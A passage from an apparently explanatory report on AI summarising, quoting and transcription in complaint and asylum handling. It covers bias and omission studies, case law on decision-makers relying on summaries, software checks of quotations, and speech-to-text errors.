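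Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. That is very few if roughly a fifth of summaries are faulty, and staff may be missing the faults or be too busy to report them. Asylum seekers can correct their interview record but can't see the summary, so the people most likely to notice an omission can't report it.

According to Open Rights Group, the tool runs on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A newer model would probably invent less, but it might still leave out as much. When Illingworth informally tested four chatbots on health questions in October 2026, the errors had gone but the omissions remained. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says the Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations, which may provide better evidence on the asylum tool.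 In June, however, the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) upheld the department's refusal to disclose further information about how it evaluated the trial.

### The same record with the gender changed

Comparing a single summary with its source does not reveal every fault. A summary might describe a woman's poor mobility accurately but mildly, and a checker would have no reason to object unless they knew that the same model had described a man's poor mobility more bluntly.

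Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether language models summarise care records differently for men and women. The study took the records of 617 older people from a London local authority and made male and female versions of each, identical except for gender. Language models then summarised both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries, an average of 48 per person. Rickman compared the summaries' sentiment, wording and themes.

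Google's Gemma showed the largest differences. Its summaries of the male versions focused more on physical and mental health and used more direct language, while its summaries of the female versions more often played down the person's needs. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender gap on any measure. Two models from 2019, used as a benchmark, showed some variation.

Because the underlying facts were identical, the gap must have come from how Gemma handled gender. Councils allocate care according to need, so a summary that understates need could lead to less help, but this is an inference, because the study didn't follow what happened to anyone's care.

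Applying this to complaints takes a little more inference. If a man and a woman describe the same neglect and the summary of the woman's complaint is milder, a case handler may treat hers as less urgent. This could happen without anyone deciding to treat women's complaints as less serious, and even if each summary passed an individual check. The risk is greatest where staff use summaries to pick out urgent cases, as they do at the Commonwealth Ombudsman.

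Gemma and Llama 3 date from 2024, and developers have released much stronger models since, so an office can't tell from these results whether its current tool has this fault. The results do show that two models released in the same year, both advanced for their time, can differ sharply on it, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about another. Rickman published the code, and an office could run a similar test by changing the gender in closed complaints and comparing the summaries. The same approach should work for other details, such as a name that suggests ethnicity, though these are harder to change without altering the facts of the complaint.

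### Four models and one set of public comments

Models can also differ over what a document is mainly about. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four LLMs (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium) 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about what food shops must stock if they accept food benefits. Each model had to classify each comment as supporting or opposing the rule and name the comment's main argument in one or two words.

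Measured against 150 comments that the researchers had labelled themselves, the models correctly identified support or opposition 91% to 96% of the time. But when the researchers grouped similar labels, all four models agreed on the main argument for only 1.4% of comments. For 78.3%, they gave three or four different answers.

The 1.4% figure overstates the disagreement. For example, a convenience store worker objected to minimum stock levels because fresh food would spoil. The four labels for this comment were "small store burden", "Inventory waste", "Small Business Impact" and "small business impact", and most people would see little difference between the first and the last two. The result also depends on how similar two labels must be before the software groups them, and the researchers had no principled way to choose that threshold.

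A second test removed much of this problem by making the models choose from 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up. All four models agreed on 29.9% of comments. Their accuracy ranged from 41% to 70% on the main argument, but was at least 91% on whether a comment expressed support or opposition. So the models did differ in how they interpreted the comments, and this didn't show in their high scores on the easier question.

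Complaint handlers need to know what a complaint is about, which is harder to identify than whether the complainant is unhappy. Nearly every complainant is unhappy, so detecting that gives the office almost no useful information. The office needs to know, for example, whether a man sent home by taxi is complaining about discharge or catering. If four models put his letter in different categories, the choice of supplier may determine which team answers him.

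The comparison with complaints is limited because the comments all concerned one technical rule, many were repetitive, and the models labelled them rather than writing full summaries. A comment can also support several reasonable readings, so some of the disagreement may reflect ambiguity in the text rather than model errors. Similarly, when a complaint raises three problems, a summary that names only one can be defensible and still leave out the one the complainant cares about most.

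In a further test, one annotator labelled 40 of the comments, saw the models' labels, and changed 21 when given the chance to revise. Twelve of the revised labels matched a reading a model had offered, and nine were readings no model had offered. Some changes may have been improvements. The annotator said that a passage one model had quoted showed that an earlier label was too narrow. One annotator can't establish how often people revise their labels after seeing a model's, but the result is a reason to doubt the asylum caseworkers who felt sure that summaries had not influenced them.

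Najera and colleagues recommend using several models and having people read the comments on which the models disagree. How much work this would save a complaint body depends on what counts as disagreement. Even with the experts' categories, a person would have to read 70% of the comments if any difference between the models counted. The share would fall to 21% if the models had to differ over support or opposition, or split into three or more categories. But the method can't catch an omission that all the models share, because they would then agree.

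## Whether a decision-maker may rely on a summary

Officials relied on other people's summaries to decide cases long before AI, and people who lost sometimes challenged this in court. The leading cases concern a livestock market, dairy farms, a uranium deposit, a bridge and a cancelled visa. An ombudsman who reads a two-page summary instead of a fifty-page file is in much the same position as the ministers in these cases, although none of the cases is about a complaint.

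### The Kansas City stockyards

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum rates that firms could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The governing statute entitled the firms to a "full hearing". An Assistant Secretary heard their oral argument, but the Secretary made the decision. The firms sued, alleging that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew only what his staff had told him.

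In the US Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". But he accepted that an examiner could take the evidence, staff could sift and analyse it, and the parties could argue in writing. The official who decides must still consider and appraise the evidence that justifies the decision. If the Assistant Secretary had made the decision after hearing the argument, the case would have raised only a question of delegation. The court sent the case back so that the firms challenging the decision could try to prove that the Secretary had ignored the evidence, without finding that he had.

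The Secretary then testified that he had dipped into a record of about 10,000 pages of testimony and over 1,000 pages of exhibits. He had also read the firms' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument, and had discussed the case with officials. In 1938 the US Supreme Court assumed that he had understood the evidence well enough, but it struck down the rates. Staff had written 180 findings, which he adopted almost unchanged, and the firms did not see them until he issued the order. The court held that a hearing includes a reasonable chance to know the other side's claims and answer them.

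The 1938 ruling gives only limited support to a right to see a summary before the decision. The officials who wrote the findings had also run the government's case against the firms, so the Secretary had in effect adopted one side's argument. An ombudsman's staff are not the complainant's opponents, but a council that summarises a complaint about itself is closer to the position of those officials.

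The dispute reached the US Supreme Court for the fourth time in 1941. By then the firms' lawyers had questioned the Secretary at another trial about how he studied the record and whom he consulted. The court ruled that this should never have happened. It compared officials to judges, who cannot be cross-examined about how they reached a judgment. The court has since allowed exceptions, mainly where there is strong evidence of bad faith. In the United States, then, an official has to consider the evidence, but the losing side can rarely question the official about whether they did.

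### Reports and briefings that left things out

A New Zealand marketing board had the power to decide which dairy company the farmers in a district could supply. A committee held a hearing and sent the board a report that recommended a decision but did not set out the evidence. The board adopted the recommendation. In Jeffs v New Zealand Dairy Production and Marketing Board (1967), the Privy Council, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, ruled that the board had failed to hear the farmers because it decided without knowing their evidence. The judges accepted that a board could have someone else take evidence, and that an accurate summary might sometimes be enough. Software that shows a case handler only a "low merit" rating for a complaint has the same defect as the committee's report, because it gives the handler nothing to judge the conclusion by.

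In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), the High Court of Australia ruled against a minister whose departmental briefing had omitted a specific fact. An Aboriginal land claim in the Northern Territory included an area where Peko-Wallsend and its partners had found a rich uranium deposit. The company had been vague about the deposit's location at the inquiry into the claim, and the inquiry's report understated what the company stood to lose. The company later wrote to the government to correct this, but the minister relied on a briefing that didn't mention the correction when deciding to grant the land.

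Chief Justice Gibbs thought a minister could reasonably rely on a summary, even one that left out something insignificant. But if the minister relies entirely on a summary that omits a material fact the law requires the minister to consider, the decision is unlawful. Justice Brennan described the facts that matter as those that "give shape and substance to the matter". Justice Mason added that a minister can't ignore material of which he has "actual or constructive knowledge", which here included what was in the department's files. On that view, an organisation can't excuse an omission by pointing out that the decision-maker never saw the document.

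The English Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2005, when it drew on Brennan's test in a case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava. However, it refused to treat ministers as knowing everything their officials know.

In the hospital taxi complaint, a summary that left out the conversation with the nurses would plainly omit a material fact. Leaving out the cold meals wouldn't undermine a decision about the man's discharge, but it would matter if he had also asked for a response about the food.

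The test covers only facts that the law requires the decision-maker to consider, which judges identify from the statute's wording and purpose. These may not include the fact that a complainant cares about most.

### The minister who didn't read the letters

In July 1994 Robert Tickner, Australia's minister for Aboriginal affairs, banned work on a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia for 25 years, to protect an area of significance to Aboriginal people. A law professor he had appointed to investigate had attached about 400 written representations from the public to the resulting report. They reached his Canberra office the day before he made the decision, when he was in or near Sydney. He saw only two of them. An adviser told him that the report reflected the representations, though she had not read them all.

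In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), the Federal Court of Australia held that a minister had not "considered" the representations made to him, as the statute required. Chief Justice Black wrote that considering a document involves "an active intellectual process" directed at it. Staff could sort the representations, group identical ones and summarise technical material, and some other representations might also be easy to summarise. But several made their point through photographs or through the way the writer had set them out, and the minister had to see those for himself. A tenant's photographs of a mouldy bedroom would be a similar case.

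Justice Burchett instead thought that staff could help the minister find out what the documents said, but that the minister couldn't adopt their view of what the documents were worth. Justice Kiefel was more lenient about the reading, and thought the minister didn't have to read each representation if staff gave him a full account of it.

The statute was unusually strict, because it expressly required the minister to consider the representations and barred him from delegating that task. Most complaint schemes let staff decide cases on the scheme's behalf, so often no single person must read everything. But the adviser's mistake could easily recur. She told the minister that one document adequately reflected 400 others, without telling him what they said. When a screen marks an AI summary as "complete", the case handler likewise gets an assurance about the source documents without learning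 what they say.

### McQueen and the 213 pages

The most recent of these cases gives decision-makers the most latitude. Joseph McQueen, an American who had lived in Australia for 22 years, lost his visa after a drug conviction and asked the immigration minister to restore it. The department prepared a 13-page summary and draft reasons for refusing, and attached 213 pages of material, including McQueen's own representations. The minister read the summary and draft reasons but none of the attachments, and decided in about 30 hours, part of which he spent travelling from Canberra to Sydney. Boughey (2024) recounts in *Departmental advice in ministerial decision-making* that the department learned of the decision from a photograph of the signed page on someone's lap, with a steering wheel visible.

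In *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), all seven judges of the High Court of Australia held that a minister may lawfully read only a summary if the material is suitable for summarising and the summary is accurate and gives a full account of the essential content. They disagreed with the lower courts, which had held that the minister should have read what McQueen wrote. The Full Federal Court thought McQueen's own account made quite a different impression from the department's "rather bland summary", and noted that the summary left out a handwritten letter that had influenced a prisoners' review board. The High Court did not accept that the summary was deficient.

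McClure and Theodorakakos (2025), in *To Cut a Long Story Short*, prefer the lower courts' approach. They argue that McQueen was trying to persuade someone, and because the minister had decided personally, McQueen had no right of appeal to a tribunal where he could put his case again. The argument has some force for complaints too, since an ombudsman's decision is often the last step short of a court. But ministers and ombudsmen can't read everything, and requiring them to would mostly lead them to delegate more.

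It is also unclear how far the ruling extends. The duty to consider McQueen's representations was only implied in the statute, and the law firm Norman Waterhouse, in *Does a decision-maker need to read all relevant documents*, doubts whether the ruling applies where a statute states the duty expressly. The firm advises councils to give decision-makers the original documents as well as the summary.

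These cases suggest a workable rule, although no court has laid it down for complaint bodies. A decision-maker may rely on a summary in place of the source record if the summary is accurate and leaves out nothing material. The rule does not apply to material that loses its meaning when summarized, or where a statute requires a particular person to read the original. It can be hard to apply, and judges split seven to four in finding that the summary of McQueen's case was an adequate substitute for his own words.

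### When the summariser is an AI

In all these cases, the summary or report came from people who had heard or read at least some of the evidence. If an LLM summarizes a complaint and the decision-maker reads only the summary, it is possible that nobody has read what the complainant wrote.

Courts let ministers rely on their departments partly because officials know the subject. Boughey argues that the rule assumes officials are professional, expert and impartial, and points to inquiries that found some Australian officials too eager to please their ministers. Boughey's article isn't about AI, but the assumption is hard to apply to AI summaries. A model may draw on more information about a subject than most officials can, but it has no official duties, and nobody can discipline it for a misleading briefing.

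It is also harder to find out how an AI summary went wrong. Tickner's adviser gave evidence for about three days. Cross-examination revealed that she had not read every representation, and the trial judge found her account of what she had told the minister "vague and nebulous". A lawyer cannot cross-examine an LLM in this way. If an office asked the model why it left out the nurses, it would produce a plausible answer, but that answer might have nothing to do with how it produced the summary. Human witnesses also misremember or rationalise, but they can say whether they opened the file.

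AI has some advantages over a human summariser. An office can keep the exact instructions, the model version, the source record and the output. It can rerun the tool with one passage changed, or test it on hundreds of closed complaints before relying on it. These checks could replace some of what the court learned from cross-examination, if the office keeps the records and the complainant can get them. The American rule against probing an official's mind shouldn't prevent that access, because a software log isn't an official's private reasoning, though agencies might argue that it reveals some of it.

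Testing summaries can also make it harder for an office to argue, if challenged legally, that it was reasonable to rely on them unchecked. The minister in Peko-Wallsend may have had no reason to suspect that his briefing was incomplete, but an office whose own testing found that about one summary in eleven was faulty knows that some of its summaries will mislead, even if it can't tell which.

None of this makes AI summaries unlawful in themselves. The rule in McQueen concerns the quality of the summary, and an accurate, complete one written by software would seem to meet it. But someone has to check that it is accurate and complete, which is difficult for any single complaint without reading the original. A court would probably accept an AI summary that a person had checked against the record, and be much more doubtful about an unchecked one.

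### The barristers' case against the Home Office

The most detailed legal argument about AI summaries concerns the Home Office's asylum tools. Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tools, commissioned a legal opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, from the barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They signed it in February 2026, and the group published it in March, a month before the summarising tool went live. The opinion is based on public information and also covers a second tool, which answers questions about conditions in asylum seekers' home countries. It is a legal argument written for a client that opposes the tools, not a ruling.

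The barristers begin with the duty to consider all relevant material. In their view, the official must consider the asylum seeker's evidence, and it isn't enough that an AI tool has done so. If the tool leaves out relevant evidence and the official relies on the summary instead of the transcript, a court could find the decision unlawful. But they concede that no issue arises if the official uses the summary as an aid and also properly considers the whole source.

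That concession matters because the Home Office says its caseworkers do this. The barristers doubt it. They found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider the whole source, and no technical measure to make them do so. They may be right, but a claimant would still have to show that the caseworker skipped or skimmed the transcript in their case. The Home Office could also cite McQueen, which doesn't bind British courts but would allow an official to read only an accurate summary. The barristers' best answer would be that British judges examine asylum decisions with special care because a mistake can send someone back to torture.

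They also argue that decisions based on faulty summaries may contain errors of fact, and that the risk is greater because the summaries lack transcript references and asylum seekers have no chance to correct them. This argument works better for some faults than for others. Under a 2004 Court of Appeal ruling, a mistake of fact can make a decision unlawful if the true fact is established and verifiable, the claimant wasn't responsible for the mistake, and the mistake played a material part in the reasoning. An invented fall on the stairs would easily meet this test, but a summary that understates a complaint probably wouldn't. A missing fact is usually easier to challenge under the duty to consider relevant material.

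Public bodies must take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know before deciding. Lawyers call this the Tameside duty, after a 1976 case about schools. The barristers say it obliges the Home Office to measure how often the tools are wrong and whether they make decisions worse, to test them for bias, and to keep monitoring them after launch. They say the Home Office should also consider alternatives, such as a tool that indexes the transcript, showing the official which paragraphs mention torture without rewriting them.

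A claimant could make this argument without proving what any one caseworker read. The argument is weaker because the Home Office did run a trial, and judges normally let a public body decide how much to investigate. They make an exception if no reasonable body would have stopped where it did. The barristers think the trial left too much out. For example, the Home Office acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test fully for differences between groups.

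The equality duty on public bodies may be a firmer basis for requiring tests. In Bridges (2020), a facial recognition case the barristers cite, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. A council that never checked whether its tool played down women's complaints could face a similar challenge.

### Whether people have a right to see the summary

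The barristers' boldest claim is that fairness entitles asylum seekers to know whether and how the Home Office is using AI on their claims, and to see the summaries. Their main reasons are that a mistake has grave consequences and that the person who gave the interview is well placed to correct an account of it. They think the Home Office is probably acting unlawfully by not telling asylum seekers about this use of AI.

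Before the barristers wrote their opinion, the department said in reply to a freedom of information request that it would not tell asylum seekers about the tool, because the tool is an additional aid and caseworkers still have to review the full transcript. It doesn't appear to have published a reply to the opinion.

*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing led by a member of Open Rights Group's staff, reports that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the principles of the AI Playbook, the government's guidance to its own departments. The Home Office referred to the pilots in its explanation. The summarising pilot preceded the Playbook, but the tool's full launch followed more than a year after the Playbook. This is embarrassing for the department but may not make the tool unlawful. The barristers themselves think it unlikely that the Playbook as a whole is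 directly binding, and use it mainly as evidence of what reasonable and fair conduct requires.

A good argument against a right to see the summary is that officials don't normally show people their working notes, and a person who can read and correct the interview transcript has already had a chance to fix errors. In Bushell v Secretary of State for the Environment (1981), the House of Lords allowed a minister to take advice from his department after a motorway inquiry without inviting the objectors to comment on it. The Home Office could say that an AI summary is a similar internal document.

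However, the Lords relied on treating a department's expertise as the minister's own. That makes sense for traffic forecasts, but when a department summarises an interview, the interviewee knows better than the department what they said. The case for showing the interviewee the summary is strongest when the decision-maker relies on it alone, and much weaker when the decision-maker also reads the full record, because the summary then has less influence on the result.

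The argument is untested. Alsherif and Deen wrote in June 2026 that the tools could be unlawful, but they relied on the opinion and cited no judgment about the tools. The argument would also need adjusting for complaints, because fairness may not entitle a complainant with little at stake to see a summary. A complaint about the loss of a home or a child's care would be much closer to the asylum cases.

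Data protection law, which the barristers also rely on, may give many complainants a simpler route. It lets people ask for a copy of their personal data and have mistakes corrected. An immigration exemption could complicate this for asylum seekers, although the barristers can't see how it would apply to the summaries. It wouldn't affect someone complaining about a hospital or a bank. The right to correction also covers incomplete data, which could help when a summary leaves something out, and it binds private companies that owe no public law duty of fairness. But an organisation normally has a month to respond to a request and may decide the complaint before then, and few people will ask for a summary they don't know exists.

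## Quoting the complainant accurately

A complainant who does get the summary may find words in quotation marks that they never used. A quotation is a claim that someone said or wrote exactly these words. A paraphrase is meant only to give the meaning of a passage in other words, and a summary also leaves things out. A quotation is by far the easiest of the three to check, because the exact words either appear in the source record or don't.

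The exact wording can decide a complaint. If a man writes that a carer "grabbed" his mother's arm and the case handler reads that the carer "took" her arm, the case handler won't see the allegation. A woman who writes "I had a feeling last spring that the bills were wrong" is describing a suspicion. If someone paraphrases this as her discovering the overcharging last spring, she may seem to have missed a twelve-month limit that runs from when she knew of the problem. A widower who writes "I don't want money, I want someone to tell me why" is asking for an explanation as his remedy, and the paraphrase "not seeking compensation" leaves that out.

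Paraphrase can make a rambling account readable, and it is enough for simple details such as a change of address. But a paraphrase inside quotation marks is worse than one without them, because it misleads readers into thinking the words are the complainant's own.

### How often models misquote

The most alarming figures date from September 2024, when Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues had Microsoft's Copilot analyse five published health research datasets for *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (2025). On average, 57.5% of Copilot's quotations did not appear in the data, though the rate varied widely between datasets. Of the quotations published by the original researchers, 14.8% were also missing, but some of those may be genuine because one dataset included only 15 of the study's 54 interviews. A reply, *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*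 (2025), used a more careful process and traced every quotation it sampled to the data.

In *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026) gave three AI tools the transcript of a two-hour focus group. The tools cited 168 passages as evidence for their themes, and only two failed outright when a researcher checked them. But 14 were the researchers' own words, even though the transcript labelled the speakers and the instructions excluded those passages. In a complaint interview, a tool that made the same mistake would attribute the case handler's question to the complainant.

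Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared many more models in *Verifiable by Construction*, a medical study. They gave 14 LLMs sections of clinical guidelines and 222 questions, and told them to back every claim with a quotation copied word for word. Software checked whether the quotations were in the cited sections, ignoring small differences in formatting. Another LLM then judged whether they fully supported the claims. The results for five of the models show the range.

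| Model | Quotations found in the source | Claims that a matching quotation fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.2% | 13.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |

The better models hardly ever misquoted, but their quotations often covered only part of the claim. One Claude Opus 5 answer recommended starting low-dose aspirin at twelve weeks of pregnancy, and the quotation beside it recommended aspirin without mentioning twelve weeks. The 37.1% isn't an error rate, because when the researchers searched the same guideline sections for further passages, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. But a busy case handler who sees a genuine quotation next to a claim will probably assume it backs the whole claim. Guidelines are much tidier than a complaint file full of forwarded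 emails and scanned letters, so models may do worse on complaints.

### A check that ordinary software can do

Checking every quotation automatically costs very little. A complaint office could adapt a method that Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, developed for summarising news stories:

1. The model copies out the passage it wants to quote and names the document.
2. Ordinary software, with no language model in it, searches that document for the passage.
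3. If the software finds the passage, it stores the quotation along with the document's name and the position of the words.
4. If it doesn't, it removes the quotation marks and labels the text as a paraphrase, or drops the text altogether.
5. The case handler sees the quotation with the sentences on either side, and can open the document at that point.

The software works out each quotation's position because a model may make up a position. *Reflecting on LLM Support in Reflexive Thematic Analysis* reports that an LLM asked for quotations from an interview invented some and supplied page and line numbers for them.

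The office also should not ask a second model to do the search. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether LLMs would notice legal citations that pointed to the wrong page of the right case, and GPT-5 caught only 55.5% of them. In 92% of the errors it missed where the citation came with a quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page, which a text search would have shown immediately.

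The search has to ignore differences such as line breaks and curly quotation marks. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) checked about five million quotations from species descriptions, where a plain search could reject a genuine quotation just because the database stored quotation marks differently. But ignoring differences in the words is dangerous. Guan's system accepts near matches above a set threshold, and on that kind of measure "I did agree to the move" is about 92% similar to "I did not agree to the move". An office that uses near matches to locate a passage should therefore print the words in the source and discard the model's version.

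Models also join separate passages into a single quotation. *GRACE* (2026), which presents a set of questions on Canadian law, found that one model often did this with parts of a statute. This can be fair with a statute, where the opening words of a section govern each item below them. In a complaint, it could attach an apology for one incident to a different one. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a stricter rule that suits complaints better, requiring a quotation to be one continuous passage of at least two words and eight characters.

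When a search for the quoted text fails, deleting the text is safer than relabelling it as a paraphrase. If the model invented the passage, removing the quotation marks leaves the invention in the summary. The "paraphrase" label is justified only if someone can point to the passage it paraphrases.

### What a match can't show

Suppose the complainant wrote "I never said he hit me". Quoting only "he hit me" reverses the meaning and could start a disciplinary case against a man the complainant had not accused. Yet the quotation is in the source, is continuous, and meets the minimum length at three words and nine characters.

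Showing the whole sentence and the sentences on either side deals with this example, but it won't help if the complainant withdraws an allegation four pages later. The same words can also occur twice, once about the caretaker and once about a neighbour, and Guan lists matching the wrong occurrence among the errors the method can't rule out. Software can reduce that risk by showing the case handler every place the words appear. It can also check the speaker's name in an interview transcript, which would catch the error in Hill and colleagues' study if the speaker labels are right.

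A complaint summary can quote someone accurately but misrepresent what they meant. In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026), an LLM and a human researcher sometimes chose the same quotations from interviews about health services, but the LLM often overgeneralised their meaning. In a complaint summary, "One nurse was short with me" might be presented as evidence of poor staff attitudes across the ward. A summary can also leave out the most important fact even when every quotation in it is accurate.

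### Mistakes in transcripts and translations

Checking a quotation against the record can't detect a mistake in the record itself. This matters most when people complain by phone or give their account at a meeting, and software transcribes what they say.

In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, on more than 13,000 clips from a collection of speech used to study aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that about 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and that 38% of these were harmful, for example because they described violence. Invented text was more common for people who paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do. Whisper is still widely used. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025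 study in which a later version produced text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech.

Newer evidence suggests that small, plausible errors may be the bigger problem for most speakers. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) tested a version of Whisper designed to invent less, using about five minutes of speech from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, recorded in a quiet room. The only thing resembling an invention was a fifteen-word utterance transcribed twice. But about 10% of the content was wrong, and 88.5% of the substituted words or phrases changed the meaning. "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that", and "I didn't know that" became "I don't know that". The second error could matter a great deal to an office working out when someone first knew about a problem.

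About a quarter of the substitutions, or roughly three a minute, changed the meaning but made sense in context and sounded like the original. Many would do no harm, and 13 speakers and one system are too few to give a general error rate. But complaint calls often have worse sound than these recordings. The system supplied words for 57 of the 69 stretches of speech that the researchers couldn't make out at all, and it skipped the other 12 without marking the gaps.

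There is less systematic evidence from public services. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied AI transcription in social work across 17 local authorities. Social workers were enthusiastic about the time it saved them, but Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, reports that they had also caught gibberish in place of names and false reports of suicidal thoughts. In CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a colleague of Parker's described one such false report, from a conversation in which nobody had mentioned suicide. The Institute's study relied on interviews, so it can't show how often these errors happen. The tools also draft notes from the conversation, so the errors may come from the drafting rather than the transcription.

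The courts service in England and Wales tested AI transcription in immigration and asylum hearings in early 2025 and found "strong accuracy", according to Solicitor News. That general rating doesn't show whether the remaining errors affected names, dates or the word "not". For workplace investigations, HR Dive reports a warning that AI could confuse "nuh uh" with "uh huh", and the law firm Mishcon de Reya says automated notes often get names wrong.

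The obvious remedy is to keep the audio and listen to a passage before quoting it. New Law Journal reports that the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, wants courts to keep recordings for this reason. The law firm Linklaters sees a risk in keeping too much. Its *On the record* (2026) advises employers to keep transcripts for as short a time as their legal duties allow, and suggests that they might not use AI transcription in formal HR meetings at all. But if an organisation deletes the audio before the complainant has had a chance to dispute the transcript, there will be nothing to check the transcript against. The listener should also hear the passage before reading the transcript, because seeing the words first affects what people think they hear. Even Harrington and colleagues, who have extensive training in phonetics, missed several errors in their first rounds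 of correction.

A quotation can match the English translation of a complaint exactly and still misstate what the complainant said. Igbo and Haitian Creole, for example, use one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so the translation of a complaint about a member of staff may use the wrong one and point to the wrong person. The office should keep the original beside the translation and label the quotation as translated. When a complaint is spoken in a less widely supported language, there may be no transcript to translate. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that some speech systems don't support Igbo or Haitian Creole.

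### Hearing complainants in their own voice

Even a perfect transcript is only useful as a record of a complainant's voice if the words were their own. The London borough of Barnet's guidance, *Using AI to help you with your complaint*, warns that AI can remove a person's voice, mask their vulnerability and hide what matters most to them. A confused letter may be the only sign that its writer needs help, and a chatbot can remove that sign by making the letter clearer.

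The argument against insisting on people's own words is that many complainants can't put their case well without help. Friends, advice workers and solicitors have long drafted complaints for them. The civil courts of England and Wales require witness statements to be in the witness's own words "if practicable", but lawyers still draft most of them. A complaint body that gave less weight to polished complaints would penalise people who had sought help because they struggled with English or writing.

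Barnet sensibly considers all complaints equally on merit, however people write them, and suggests prompts for those who use AI. One prompt is to simplify the text while keeping the person's tone. Another is to produce a "polite" and "non-legal" final version, which could undo the first by turning "grabbed" back into "took".

Quotations from complaints that AI drafted are harder to interpret. In SHRM's *Stay Neutral with AI-Drafted Workplace Allegations* (2026), Rachel Reddick, an American workplace investigator, describes one such complaint, written in confident legal language. When interviewed, the complainant was vague about key details and withdrew some of the allegations. Reddick adds that some complainants deny that events in their own complaints happened, which suggests that AI may have invented them.

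A quotation from such a text shows what the complainant submitted and, if they read the text and stand by it, what they allege. It is weak evidence of how they felt, how much law they know or how they would have described the event themselves. Reddick recommends separating the labels in a complaint from what the person says happened, and both from the evidence for it. A worker who can't explain "retaliatory animus" may still be able to describe losing all her shifts the week after she complained. If a complainant backs down in an interview, investigators should be just as careful not to treat that as proof that nothing happened, because people also back down when they are nervous or afraid of their manager.

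Speech reported inside the complaint needs the most care. Suppose a worker types "he basically said I was too old for it" into a chatbot, and the finished grievance reads, "My manager told me, 'You are too old for this role.'" She skims and sends it. Any check of the quotation against the grievance will pass, because the sentence is there. But her manager can truthfully deny saying those words, which may damage her credibility even though he said something very close.

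Her messages to the chatbot, if she still has them, are better evidence than the grievance, and an investigator can ask for them without implying that she did anything wrong. Until then, the investigator should write that the grievance attributes those words to the manager. If she confirms that he said "too old" but can't remember the rest, only those two words belong in quotation marks.

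## Clarifying questions and how they shape an account

The worker who remembers only "too old" might recall more of the conversation or start to remember something her manager never said, depending on how the investigator questions her. Clarifying questions ask a complainant about something unclear or missing in the account, and their wording alone can change the answer. In an experiment by the psychologists Loftus and Palmer, people who had watched a film of a car accident estimated the cars' speed differently when the question used "contacted" rather than "hit".

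Suppose a woman in Adelaide writes to her energy ombudsman: "My bills have doubled since the man came about the meter. I rang and got nowhere. They say they'll cut me off and my son's insulin is in the fridge." The office needs more information and could ask for it in several ways.

| Kind of question | Example | What it leaves to her |
|---|---|---|
| Open | "What has happened since the man came about the meter?" | What to mention, and in what order |
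| Closed | "Did he replace the meter?" | Yes or no |
| Leading | "What did he say when he replaced the faulty meter?" | Very little, because it tells her that he replaced the meter and that it was faulty |
| Screening | "Have you contacted your provider?" | Whether her complaint goes any further |

An open question can bring out things nobody would have thought to ask about. The woman complaining about her bills might mention that she bought an electric heater the same week, which could explain them. Questions that begin with "who", "when" or "where" fall between open and closed, and help fill gaps in what she has already said. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard advice for interviewing children, which is to use closed questions sparingly because a child may guess. Adults also guess, so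 the woman may say yes to "Did he replace the meter?" when she only saw a man with a toolbox.

### Screening questions that end a complaint

A question is a screening question if its answer determines where the complaint goes, and it can be worded in any of these ways.

The Energy and Water Ombudsman of South Australia (EWOSA) handles disputes between households and their suppliers. One version of its online form, *Submit a Complaint*, first asks whether the person is without electricity, gas or water, and tells anyone without power or water to phone immediately. This is a good screening question because an open question would only waste time here.

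The form then asks, "Have you contacted your provider to try to resolve your complaint?" If the woman rang twice, waited forty minutes each time and gave up, she could honestly answer yes or no. The form explains that she must give the supplier a chance first, and that if she hasn't, the office will record her contact and refer her back. It then asks, "Do you still wish to submit a complaint?" Many people in her position would take this as a suggestion to leave, and would do so.

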